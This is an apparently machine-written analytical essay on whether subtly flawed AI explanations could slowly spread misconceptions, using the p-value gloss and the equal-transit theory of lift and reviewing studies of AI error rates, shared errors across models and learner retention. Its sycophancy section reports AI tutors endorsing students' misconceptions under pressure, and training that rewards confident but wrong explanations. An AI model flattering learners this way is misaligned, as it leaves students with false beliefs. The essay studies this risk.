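# Long-run drift of human understanding from subtly flawed AI explanations

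## The question, and what counts as a subtly flawed explanation

People learn how things work largely from explanations, and a growing share of those explanations comes from AI systems. An explanation can read well, answer the question and still be wrong in one small place. Long-run drift of human understanding is the possibility that such small errors, repeated to many people over years, make a false belief common in a profession or a whole population without anyone noticing. Researchers have measured parts of this process, mostly in short experiments, but no study has yet followed the whole process over years. The case for concern therefore depends on several separate claims, any of which could be wrong.

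The *p*-value, a number reported with most experimental results in medicine and psychology, is an example of how small the error can be. Suppose patients given a drug do better than patients given a placebo. The drug may have worked, or the drug group may have happened to include healthier patients. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the drug does nothing. More exactly, the calculation assumes a whole statistical model, and "no effect" (the null hypothesis) is usually one part of it, as the American Statistical Association explains in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when *p* is below 0.05.

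Many people learn a slightly different version of the definition, that *p* below 0.05 means at most a 5% chance that the result is due to chance. This version reverses a conditional probability, though it sounds like a paraphrase. The definition concerns how often such data turn up when there is no effect, while this version concerns how often there is no effect given such data. Wasserstein and Lazar explicitly reject it in the second of the statement's six principles.

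Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, calculates how large an error the reversal can produce. In the example, 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and each is tested in an experiment with 80% power, meaning that it detects a real effect four times in five. The true hypotheses then yield 80 significant results. Of the 900 false ones, 5% are significant by chance, which adds 45. Of the 125 significant results, 45 are therefore false, which is 36% rather than the 5% that someone who has learned the gloss would expect.

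In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of the hypotheses is true, the threshold is $\alpha$ and the power is $w$, then

$$\text{false share of significant results} = \frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{\alpha(1-\pi) + w\pi}$$

so $\alpha$ cannot settle the matter alone. The expected results per 1,000 hypotheses, at a threshold of 0.05, vary widely:

| True hypotheses | Power | True positives | False positives | False share |
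|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 10% | 30% | 30 | 45 | 60% |
| 50% | 80% | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 55% | 80% | 440 | 22.5 | 5% |

*Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* (2018) describes power as low as that in the 30% row as common in published neuroscience. The last row comes from a reply to Colquhoun, *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, which objects that the 36% depends on assuming that scientists guess right only one time in ten. If they guess right 55% of the time, the false share is 5%, which matches the gloss. That is a fair objection to any single figure for the damage, but it doesn't make the gloss correct, because the match at 55% is a coincidence. A person who relies on the gloss can't tell a field where it holds from one where it is off by a factor of seven, and someone who works only in the first sort of field could use it for years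 without being visibly wrong.

People made this error long before AI. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including people who teach statistics. Even a guide for researchers, *Tutorials in population neuroimaging* (2022), describes the *p*-value as the probability that an association "is due to chance, assuming the null hypothesis is true". But if the null hypothesis is true and the study is unbiased, any association it finds is due to chance, so that probability is 100%.

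### Terms

An answer gives a fact or a verdict, for instance that a result is significant. An explanation gives the reasons or workings behind it, so that the learner can handle the next case without asking. An AI explainer is an AI system that someone uses to learn why or how something is so, not only to get an answer, so the same chatbot can be an explainer in one use and not in another.

A good explanation should produce understanding, which Catherine Elgin illustrates with geometry in *Is Understanding Factive?* (2009). A student can know all the axioms and proofs by memorising them, but a student who understands geometry can also reason about new problems and judge where geometrical reasoning stops being useful. A flawed explanation may therefore do more harm than a flawed answer, because it keeps leading people to wrong answers when they apply it to new questions.

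A misconception is a stable false belief about how something works, so it produces predictable wrong answers. Someone who believes the gloss about *p*-values will say 5% every time, while someone who is merely confused might say anything. A subtle flaw is an error that an explanation's intended reader would probably not notice and that leads to wrong conclusions in some cases. Whether a flaw is subtle therefore depends on the reader, and good prose can make it harder to notice. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation of several chatbots, found that fluent wording and plausible citations hid distortions of meaning from the people judging the answers.

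An error is systematic if it recurs in the same direction whenever someone asks the same kind of question. Systematic errors lead users to agree with each other, and most people take agreement as a sign of truth. If a chatbot instead put the false share at 5% on Monday and at 50% on Tuesday, its users would contradict each other, and somebody might look it up. An error is shared if several models, or many people, make it in the same way.

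Drift is a slow change, across a whole group, in how common a misconception is. It can run in either direction, so a population that gradually unlearns the *p*-value gloss is drifting too. (Oliveira and colleagues also write of "cognitive drift", but they mean that their evaluators leaned more on surface cues as the tasks grew denser.)

Drift is easy to confuse with some related worries. Skill loss means that people can no longer do something unaided, whereas people affected by drift may compute *p*-values as well as ever but misread them. Loss of diversity means that opinions converge, which can happen even when everyone converges on the truth. Deception requires someone who intends the false belief, but drift could happen even if every developer and user acted in good faith.

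### Kinds of subtle flaw

Most of the examples needed here come from the popular account of how a wing lifts an aeroplane. In this account, the wing's upper surface is curved and therefore longer than the lower one. Air that parts at the front edge has to meet again at the back edge, so the air on top has to travel farther and moves faster. By Bernoulli's equation, faster air has lower pressure, so the higher pressure underneath pushes the wing up.

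NASA's *Equal Transit Theory Interactive* lists this among the most widely circulated incorrect explanations of lift. In the University of Cambridge's *Airflow across a wing*, the aerodynamicist Holger Babinsky says that when he asks audiences who has heard it, 95% raise their hands, and only a handful know that it is wrong. That is a show of hands at talks, not a survey, but the belief is still unlikely to be rare. The science site BBVA OpenMind reported that an earlier generation of ChatGPT also gave this explanation.

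The account is right that the air above moves faster and has lower pressure, but it relies on a *false causal mechanism*, since the two streams don't have to meet again. In *How do wings work?*, Babinsky (2003) released a line of smoke ahead of a wing in a wind tunnel, and the smoke that went over the top reached the back edge clearly ahead of the rest. He explains lift by the bending of the flow instead. Air that follows a curved path needs a force towards the inside of the curve, and only a difference in pressure can supply it. Pressure therefore rises with distance from the centre of the curve, at a rate of $\rho v^2/R$ for air of density $\rho$ and speed $v$ on a curve of radius $R$. Across the bent flow, pressure falls from atmospheric far above the wing to a lower value at the upper surface, and rises from atmospheric far below it to a higher value at the lower surface. The pressure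 difference between the two surfaces produces the lift.

The claim about the longer upper surface is an *overgeneralised finding*. NASA suggests that it began with early wings, which were longer on top and lifted well. Their lift came from how they turned the air. A paper aeroplane's flat wing is the same length on both sides, and some modern low-drag wings are longer underneath.

Bernoulli's equation is sound physics, but the popular account uses it with a *dropped condition*. As Babinsky points out, the equation relates speed to pressure along a single streamline, the path that a parcel of air follows. Two streamlines can be compared only if both come from a region of uniform speed and pressure. Teachers often "demonstrate" the equation by blowing over the top of a drooping sheet of paper, which rises. But the moving air comes from the teacher's lungs and the air below comes from the room,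 so the equation can't be used to compare them. The sheet rises because it is curved, and a straight sheet hanging vertically stays where it is when someone blows down one side.

A right answer with a wrong reason is harder to catch, since checking the answer won't reveal the error. A scientist whose hypotheses are true half the time might tell a student that, because the significance threshold is 0.05, about 5% of the laboratory's significant findings are false. The correct figure is 6%, so the student's belief is nearly true. But if the student moves to a group that screens long-shot drug candidates and applies the same reasoning there, the estimate will be far too low.

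Explanations of the *p*-value can also go wrong by mixing two incompatible frameworks. Lytsy and colleagues trace the standard procedure to a fusion of two theories from the 1920s and 1930s. For the statistician Ronald Fisher, the *p*-value measured the strength of evidence in one particular set of data. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule for action that used a threshold fixed in advance and, over many repetitions, would wrongly reject a true null hypothesis no more than, say, 5% of the time. That 5% describes the procedure over many repetitions, but an explanation that carelessly combines the two theories applies it to a single result.

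Combining two models can go wrong even when each is useful for its own purpose. Elgin (2020), in *Replies*, gives an example from nuclear physics, where one model treats the nucleus of an atom as a liquid drop and another gives it a rigid shell. If a student combined them into a single picture, that picture would not represent anything.

These kinds overlap, and one explanation can contain several. In all of them, the flawed version gives the right result in the cases people check most often. The popular account of lift, for example, correctly predicts that aeroplanes fly, and even Babinsky concedes that it "gives the correct answer".

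### Simplification or error

Every explanation leaves things out, and many good ones assert things that are strictly false. For example, astronomers may treat planets as points with no size when calculating their paths, an example from the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Elgin's book on the subject, *True Enough*. If any falsehood counted as a flaw, all science teaching would be flawed, and calling an AI explanation flawed would be uninformative.

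Philosophers have argued over where to draw the line by asking whether understanding requires truth. Jonathan Kvanvig argues in *Responses to Critics* (2009) that a person can understand a subject while holding some false beliefs at its edges, but that the central ones have to be true. Elgin thinks this requirement would disqualify much of science. Her main example is the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its temperature and quantity. It describes a gas whose molecules take up no space and do not attract each other. No such gas could exist, yet physicists use the law to understand real gases and have no plans to replace it with something truer. She calls such idealisations felicitous falsehoods because they bring out facts that the complications of real cases would hide.

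This may let in too much. Carter and Gordon object that if understanding doesn't require truth, it is hard to explain why people treat the facts as relevant when they argue over who understands something. Elgin has a partial reply, since she requires the theory as a whole to answer to the evidence even though some of its sentences are false. She also distinguishes idealisations from plain mistakes that happen to help. On her view, a child who thinks that humans descended from apes has some grasp of evolution, but the belief is a defect that the child should outgrow.

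Kvanvig replies to the gas example that scientists understand more than the model. They also know how far it idealises and which aspects of reality it is meant to illuminate, and those beliefs are true. Elgin accepts most of this in practice. She says scientists know that their models are inaccurate, *accept* them for use in reasoning without believing them, and are entitled to do so where the inaccuracy does not matter. She also warns that such falsehoods can't be freely carried over to other settings. The two still disagree about the word "understanding", but they agree that the user has to know roughly where the falsehood stops being harmless.

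Both accounts lead to the same verdict on the two physical examples. The ideal gas law becomes more accurate as a gas gets thinner, because the size and attraction of the molecules matter less. For air in a bicycle pump, the error is too small for a cyclist to notice. For propane in a cylinder, the law fails outright. Most of the propane is liquid, but the law assumes that molecules don't attract each other, and such molecules would never condense. A student who had learned the assumptions along with the law could have predicted that failure.

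Equal transit has no comparable range in which it is nearly right. Babinsky notes a theoretical result that a wing would produce no lift if the air above and the air below reached the back edge together, so the assumption is accurate only when there is no lift to explain. If the upper surface is 1.5% longer, equal transit implies that the air above moves 1.5% faster, and the resulting pressure difference is $1.015^2 - 1$, or about 3%, of $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2$. For a light aeroplane at 65 miles an hour, that would support two or three per cent of its weight. Equal transit also cannot explain how planes fly upside down, since the longer surface is then underneath. It fails Elgin's standard because it hides the fact that matters, the turning of the air, and it fails Kvanvig's because its central claim is false.

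An incomplete explanation is also different from a subtly flawed one. According to Scientific American, Bernoulli's theorem alone does not explain why the air above the wing moves faster. This leaves a gap that a student can ask about. The equal-transit explanation fills that gap with a false claim, and the student stops asking. Babinsky's account leaves out friction, but this is an acceptable simplification because he states the omission and says that without friction the air would not follow the wing as it does.

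This suggests a working test that doesn't require settling the philosophy, which is whether the error changes what the learner would predict or do in cases they will meet. The equal-transit explanation of lift probably passes for an airline passenger but fails for a student pilot. It attributes lift to the wing's shape and leaves out the angle at which the wing meets the air. Lift depends heavily on that angle, and beyond a certain point the flow breaks away from the upper surface and lift drops suddenly (a stall). Babinsky believed in 2003 that the Royal Air Force's instruction manuals used the popular account. A pilot who learns about stalls separately may come to no harm, and the test allows for that because it concerns what people end up predicting and doing.

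The test's weakness is that nobody knows in advance which cases a learner will meet. A harmless flaw can become harmful when the learner changes jobs, as it did for the student who moved to the drug-screening group. This matters more for an AI explainer than for a teacher who knows the class, because the AI may give the same explanation to the passenger and the pilot. The test also ignores any value that true belief has for its own sake. Its advantage is that researchers can apply it by asking people a question on which the sound and flawed explanations lead to different predictions.

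### The argument in five premises

The worry about drift is that if people keep learning from AI explainers as they do now, some misconceptions will become much more common across whole groups without the groups noticing. This conclusion depends on five premises, any of which could be false. If one is false, the argument as stated fails, but if a premise holds only for some subjects or some users, drift could still occur in those cases.

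1. **AI explanations contain systematic flaws.** Subtle flaws occur often enough to matter and recur in the same direction, preferably across several models. The premise is false if the flaws are very rare, or if they scatter so that different users come away with different errors.

2. **People absorb the flaws.** Uptake, the share of people given a flawed explanation who come to reason by it, is substantial, and there is carry-over: they repeat the AI system's error when they no longer have its help. The premise is false if people take the answer and forget the explanation, or if what they already know protects them.

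3. **The resulting misconceptions last.** They survive for months or years, through further study and ordinary experience. The premise is false if they fade within days, or if the first awkward case dislodges them.

4. **Ordinary checking misses them.** Readers' own scrutiny, colleagues, examinations and failed predictions mostly let them through. The premise is false if any of these reliably catches the error before it becomes common.

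5. **They spread faster than people correct them.** In a given period, more people acquire the misconception than lose it. Here the AI explainers themselves count on both sides, because a system that installs one false belief may remove others, including the ones that textbooks put there. The premise is false if, for the misconception in question, the removals keep pace.

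## How often AI explanations are flawed, and whether models share the same flaws

For drift to begin, AI explanations must contain subtle flaws often enough to matter, and those flaws must tend in the same direction. Evidence on how often they occur comes mostly from small audits of older models. Researchers have more evidence on whether models err in the same direction, having compared wrong answers from hundreds of them, but nearly all of it covers only the answers, not the explanations behind them.

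### Feedback on a statistics exam

*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examines the feedback that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave to 70 students in Munich who took a mock exam in introductory statistics. For each of 38 exercises, GPT-4 received the task, the student's answer, the scoring guidelines and the correct solution, so it only had to explain why the answer was right or wrong. One author, who also grades the real exam, read all 2,389 pieces of feedback, and a colleague checked the ones that looked wrong. They found errors in 167, or 7%.

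Within that average, students who had answered correctly got flawed feedback 2.6% of the time, and students who had answered wrongly got it 11% of the time. The feedback was less reliable for the students who needed it more, and they were presumably also less able to spot a mistake.

Herklotz and colleagues separate errors that a student would probably notice from errors that "silently" introduce a wrong concept. A noticeable error affected ten students who correctly wrote that people spend 0.3021 euros more on holidays for each extra euro of household income. The model marked this wrong and gave 30 cents as the right figure. A silent error occurred in a regression exercise with a variable coded 1 for households with children and 0 for households without. In 30 cases the model described this variable as the number of children. A student who accepted this would read the result as the effect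 of each additional child, when it compares households with and without children.

Other silent errors included 14 explanations that showed one formula for the chi-squared statistic while describing the steps of another, eight that confused ranked categories with unranked ones, and six that mixed up which correlation coefficient suits which data. Together with the 30 about children, these come to about 58 pieces of feedback, or 2.4% of the total. That share is only a rough guide to how common silent errors were, since the examples don't cover every error and some students may have noticed these.

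Some of the errors were clearly systematic. Nearly half the students got feedback that used the wrong data table for one exercise, and nearly half got the mistaken account of the children variable. But the wording of those questions seems to have caused the errors, and a student who receives quartiles from the wrong table doesn't learn anything false about quartiles in general.

The model is also old. The exam, held in January 2024, used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that developers have since replaced several times. The study still shows that a model can have the right answer and explain it wrongly, but its 7% figure is not an estimate for current systems.

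### Explanations of statistical significance

Many researchers treat a *p*-value just below 0.05 as showing an effect and one just above it as showing none. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tested whether AI models do the same. In one question, 52% of patients recover on drug A and 44% on drug B, and there are no earlier studies. The model has to choose which drug gives a new patient the better chance of recovery. For someone with no other information, the probability that drug A is better is $1 - p/2$. That is 97.55% if *p* is 0.049 and 97.45% if *p* is 0.051, so there is no reason to answer differently in the two cases.

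In 2024, the researchers asked 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the question 100 times each. All but one of the models changed their answers at the threshold to some degree, typically from "drug A" to "it cannot be determined". A cautious statistician could defend the second answer only by also giving it at 0.049. Adding the American Statistical Association's six principles to the question, including the one that warns against relying on a threshold, did not help. Claude 3 Haiku, the one model that had avoided the error, began to make it. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early model trained to reason step by step, also made the error.

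The flaw depended on the question's wording, though. Several of the same models did well on both sides of the threshold when asked which drug doctors should prescribe. The tests also mostly recorded multiple-choice answers rather than explanations. McShane and colleagues did ask for some explanations, which focused on statistical significance even when the question contained no *p*-value.

*Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests*, a 2026 comparison of six model configurations, asked each configuration to judge 25 statements about statistical tests, all of them false, and graded the explanations as well as the verdicts. The models rejected most of the statements. They made far fewer mistakes when they received the statements one at a time instead of in a batch, and some configurations then made none. But when a model correctly rejected a statement, its explanation often introduced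 a new fallacy, which grading the verdicts alone would have missed. For example, the models neglected the assumptions behind a test, overstated what an interval estimate shows, or mixed different logics of inference.

How much this matters depends on how strictly one grades, because the list of fallacies includes "oversimplification" and some simplifications are harmless. The study shows that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a sound explanation, but it doesn't measure how many readers would form a false belief.

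### What is known about current models

Models from late 2026 make far fewer mistakes on simple questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

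The difference between those figures helps show whether the errors are systematic. Each of the top five models answered correctly at least once in every family, which looks more like occasional lapses than fixed false beliefs, although a model could still fail on a particular wording every time. Lapses are less of a worry for drift because they leave different users with different wrong answers. The benchmark also overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had got wrong. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and reading images has little to do with explaining how something works.

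However, all of these are short answers. Of the studies described so far, only Herklotz and colleagues and the comparison of 25 misinterpretations grade the explanations themselves, and neither gives a rate of faulty explanations for the models people use now. That rate has probably fallen along with the rate of wrong answers. But an explanation can be faulty even when the answer is correct, as happened in Munich, where the model was supplied with every answer. A learner who gets a correct answer with a faulty explanation also has no obvious reason to complain, so developers are likely to hear less about faulty explanations than about wrong answers.

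### Why the remaining errors sound right

Flawed explanations seem plausible partly because developers and users can fix or discard the errors they notice. As models improve, the remaining errors are increasingly ones that people don't notice. Two features of how developers train models also make errors seem more plausible.

Models learn from text written by people, including their mistakes, such as those about the significance threshold. McShane and Gal had earlier put the same questions to academic researchers, who also changed their answers when the p-value crossed 0.05. Statisticians did too, though somewhat less than others. Training data written by such people will repeat the error constantly, usually in published papers that state it with confidence.

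Later training may stop a model from stating an error without removing the habit that produced it. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that models learn to reject a social prejudice when asked about it directly, but that it still affects their decisions. Their evidence concerns race, weight and similar categories, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of factual misconceptions. But the pattern resembles the result for the 25 false statements, which the models rejected while using fallacious reasoning in their explanations.

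Developers also train models to produce the kinds of responses that people rate highly or prefer in comparisons. If the raters can't tell that an explanation is wrong, they may reward it for being clear, confident or agreeable. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* that this is a particular problem in teaching, because a good tutor sometimes has to tell students things they don't want to hear. They note that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too agreeable.

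One study measured this with short dialogues in which a student states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the student then presses the tutor to agree. The student might cite lecture notes, ask not to be told they are wrong, or defend the mistake with advanced jargon that doesn't apply at their level. Two models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the tutor. In 14.1% of 4,529 responses, the tutor endorsed the misconception or made the correction unclear.

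| Kind of pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea for reassurance | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Misplaced jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |

The true figure may be higher. The same two models did the first round of grading, and Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed the cases where the models disagreed, plus a sample where they agreed. In that sample, the reviewers failed 10 of the 98 responses that both models had passed. If that proportion held for every response both models passed, the rate would be about 23%. On the other hand, an AI model generated the misconceptions, the student always pushed back, and Kasneci and Kasneci decided which polite replies counted as giving in. None of these figures measures how often a tutor gives in during ordinary use.

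Sycophancy also affects drift differently from the other flaws, because a tutor that gives in confirms whatever the student already believed. Students who start with different misconceptions therefore keep different ones. The effect has the same direction across a population only if the misconception is already common, and even then the AI tutor fails to correct it rather than spreading it. The failures clustered in a small number of misconceptions within each subject, so some misconceptions may go uncorrected much more often than others.

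### Why it matters whether errors are shared

Suppose five colleagues each learn about a topic from a different source, and each source is wrong 7% of the time about some true-or-false question. If the sources err independently, at least three of the five are wrong with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.07)^k(0.93)^{5-k} \approx 0.3\%$$

so when the colleagues compare notes, the majority will nearly always be right. If instead all five sources make the same errors, the majority is wrong 7% of the time, and comparing notes achieves nothing. It even does some harm, since the colleagues now have four confirmations of a false belief.

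Real sources fall somewhere in between. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, describes this with a simple model in which some questions defeat every source at once, and on all other questions the sources err independently. Keeping each source's total error rate at 7%, that model gives the following results for five sources:

| Questions that defeat all five | Correlation between any two sources' errors | Majority wrong |
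|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 0.13 | 1.2% |
| 2% | 0.27 | 2.1% |
| 3.5% | 0.48 | 3.5% |
| 7% | 1 | 7% |

Even a small share of shared errors accounts for most of the majority's mistakes. Adding sources doesn't help much, because it can only reduce the mistakes that come from independent errors. With a hundred sources, the majority in the third row would still be wrong 2% of the time.

If the five colleagues all use the same chatbot, the last row applies to any error it makes systematically, no matter how much it differs from other chatbots. Comparisons between models therefore matter mainly for people who use different models or check one against another.

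### How alike the models' errors are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer in 60% of these cases on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models answering questions with more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

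Some of this agreement may come from flaws in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 of its models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same option, and such agreement was sometimes due to flaws in the test. Faulty questions make up a larger share of a strong model's supposed errors than of a weak model's, because the strong model makes fewer real ones. This could partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy, but it seems unlikely to explain why almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance, or why the average was roughly two or three times the chance rate.

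Asking the same model again won't necessarily reveal an error. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 graduate students put difficult science and mathematics questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family of models, 50 times per question. On 77% of the science items, GPT-4.1 itself gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, by contrast, the best models did not make the same errors every time. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions, since Ding used graduate-level science and GPT-4.1 is weaker than the leading models of late 2026. This suggests that errors are most systematic near the limit of a model's ability, which a learner is unlikely to know. In a smaller check, GPT and Claude models also shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict, though the evidence came from the smaller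 models.

Checking with a second model helps, but less than it would if the models erred independently. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, start from a standard formula. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then both accept the same false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

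In tests of 15 models, the written verdicts of different models had an average correlation of about 0.25. At that correlation, two models that each had a 7% error rate would both accept a given false claim 2.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% if their errors were independent. A user who learned something false from one model and asked the other would therefore hear it confirmed about 30% of the time, rather than 7%.

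The models Gorbett and colleagues tested had higher error rates than that, and on average a pair jointly accepted 13% of the false claims. The accuracy of the two models mattered more than whether they came from different developers, which made little difference. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but jointly accepted only slightly fewer false claims (8.9% against 9.8%). With a second way of reading the verdicts, the different-family pairs did slightly worse. The paper also cites a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about as much independent information as two.

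Chen tested 67 models, including leading ones from mid-2026 such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on how often pairs of models fail together predicted about 2%. The failure rate also depended on the format of the question. Chen asked 79 graduate-level science questions in two forms. In multiple choice, at least one model answered each question correctly. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on ten questions, or 12.7%. Explanations are closer to the written form, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often every model fails at once. But these figures count every question that all the models failed, whether or not they gave the same wrong answer. If the answers differed, a user who compared them would see that something was wrong.

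Models also tend to make the errors that people make. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared models with students on 3,202 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most popular wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 33% by chance. Even a very small model did so about half the time. This doesn't prove that the models picked up the students' misconceptions from their training text, since some wrong options are closer to the truth and would tempt anyone. The study used older models that anyone can download, which make many more errors than the leading ones.

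If the pattern holds for explanations, AI explainers are more likely to keep existing misconceptions common than to introduce new ones. The *p*-value gloss and the equal-transit account of lift are both existing misconceptions. The AI's contribution would then be hard to see, because a lecturer who hears a familiar mistake from a student has no particular reason to suspect it came from a chatbot.

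## What people retain from a flawed explanation once the AI is gone

A misconception can spread through a population only if people keep reasoning from it when no AI is there to repeat it. Testing this requires an experiment in which people first do a task with help from an AI that makes errors, then do similar tasks alone. A comparison group works without the AI throughout, because people also make mistakes of their own. If the people who had the AI's help later make more of its particular errors than the comparison group does, they have retained those errors.

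Researchers have run several experiments of this kind since 2023, nearly all in a single sitting. In most, the AI gave wrong answers without any explanation. In the experiment closest to a subtly flawed explanation, people received right answers with false reasons.

### Right answers with false reasons

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, asked 160 people in the United States to sort photographs of buildings into three styles: Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Everyone read a short description of each style and classified six photographs alone. Then, split into four groups of 40, they classified twelve more. One group had no help, and a second saw an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A third saw the answer with a correct explanation. The fourth saw the answer with an incorrect explanation, such as one that attributed features typical of Art Deco to an Art Nouveau building.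 The answers were right in all three groups that saw them. Finally, everyone classified six new photographs without help and described each style in their own words. The session took about 15 minutes.

| Help received | Score with help | Score alone afterwards | Score for written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 51% | 57% |
| Answers only | 88% | 65% | 62% |
| Answers with correct explanations | 93% | 73% | 60% |
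| Answers with incorrect explanations | 86% | 63% | 55% |

Guessing would give a classification score of 33%.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone, which they call a "misinformation effect", but the scores support a weaker claim. On the final six photographs, the misled group scored 9 points below the group with correct explanations, or about half a photograph per person. After correction for multiple comparisons, the *p*-value for this gap is .085, which they call significant because they use a threshold of 0.1. The test was also one-sided, so it counted only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the *p*-value. There may still be an effect, but the study was too small to tell a trivial one from a large one. The reported test result implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point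 higher for the misled group to about 20 points lower.

That comparison also mixes the harm from a false explanation with the benefit of a true one. The group that saw only answers is a better comparison, because it differs from the misled group only in not seeing the false explanations. The two groups scored 65% and 63%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The misled group also scored 12 points higher than the people who had no AI. Its members had seen twelve correctly labeled buildings, and presumably learned from them what each style looks like.

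The paper also reports that performance dropped most in the misled group once the help stopped. It fell by 22.7 points, only slightly more than the 22.5 points in the group that had seen only answers. People who never had any help also lost almost 10 points, so the last photographs may have been harder.

The written descriptions are better evidence of harm. A language model graded them for correctness, and the misled group scored 55% against 62% for the answers-only group (corrected *p* = .046). One would expect this if people learned to recognise the styles from the labels but picked up a wrong account of what defines each style from the explanations. Such a person would classify ordinary buildings correctly and make mistakes only where the false feature matters, much as someone with the *p*-value gloss makes mistakes only in some fields.

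But the evidence for this is thin. The misled group's descriptions were not clearly worse than those of people who had no AI (57%). The study also doesn't directly measure whether people absorbed the false features, because the correctness score doesn't distinguish repeating those features from writing something vague. And the design didn't require the false explanations to be consistent with each other. If they gave Art Deco features to one Art Nouveau building and Georgian features to the next, people would have learned less from them than from a systematic error.

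### Learning from a chatbot that makes mistakes

Errors do much more damage when they affect the problem the learner is trying to solve. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025), 177 college students and adult learners worked through practice problems in introductory statistics with a chatbot that the researchers had programmed to make specific factual errors about the topics. Learners could check its answers in an online textbook or on the web, and earned a small bonus for reporting a problem.

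Learners whose chatbot made errors had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Li's university. They got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for learners whose chatbot made no errors.

These scores come from practice with the chatbot still available, so they measure how people use a flawed explanation in front of them, not what they retain. The design was also quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The losses were larger for women and for people who knew less about the subject. If beginners are generally more affected, that weakens the case of the argument's critics, because beginners have the most reason to ask for explanations.

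A low practice score can also come from copying. *The Wrong Test* (2026) discusses an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students practised mathematics with GPT-4, which was right on 51% of the problems, made logical errors on 42% and made arithmetic errors on 8%. Students who read the working should catch arithmetic errors more easily than logical ones, but both kinds lowered practice scores by similar amounts, so the students seem to have copied the output without studying it. People who do that learn little, but they don't learn the false reasoning either. This is a weakness in the second premise, because careless users may avoid misconceptions that conscientious users would absorb.

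Careful users may be safe too if they notice the errors. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave 252 learners twelve mathematics problems. Three groups got feedback from a language model that was always correct, wrong half the time or always wrong, and a fourth group got no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those who got none. They also spent more time on the task, felt more confused and rated the feedback as less accurate, so Steinbach and colleagues suggest that spotting the errors made them think harder.

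This finding shows that an error in an explanation is not always harmful. Subtle flaws could still cause drift, since readers would probably miss them. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time, which is closer to ordinary use than constant error, showed no significant improvement. Errors may be harder to spot among correct feedback, but the study was not designed to test that.

### Repeating the AI's errors

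The clearest evidence of carry-over comes from a much simpler task. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) showed people images of invented tissue samples made up of dark and light cells. The rule was that a patient has the disease if most of the cells are dark (for half of the participants, if most are light). After practising the rule, some people classified samples that each came with a "positive" or "negative" label from a supposed AI, while others classified the same samples without labels. The AI was wrong only about samples with 40% dark cells, which it always called positive, so in the first two experiments it was right on 50 of the 60 samples.

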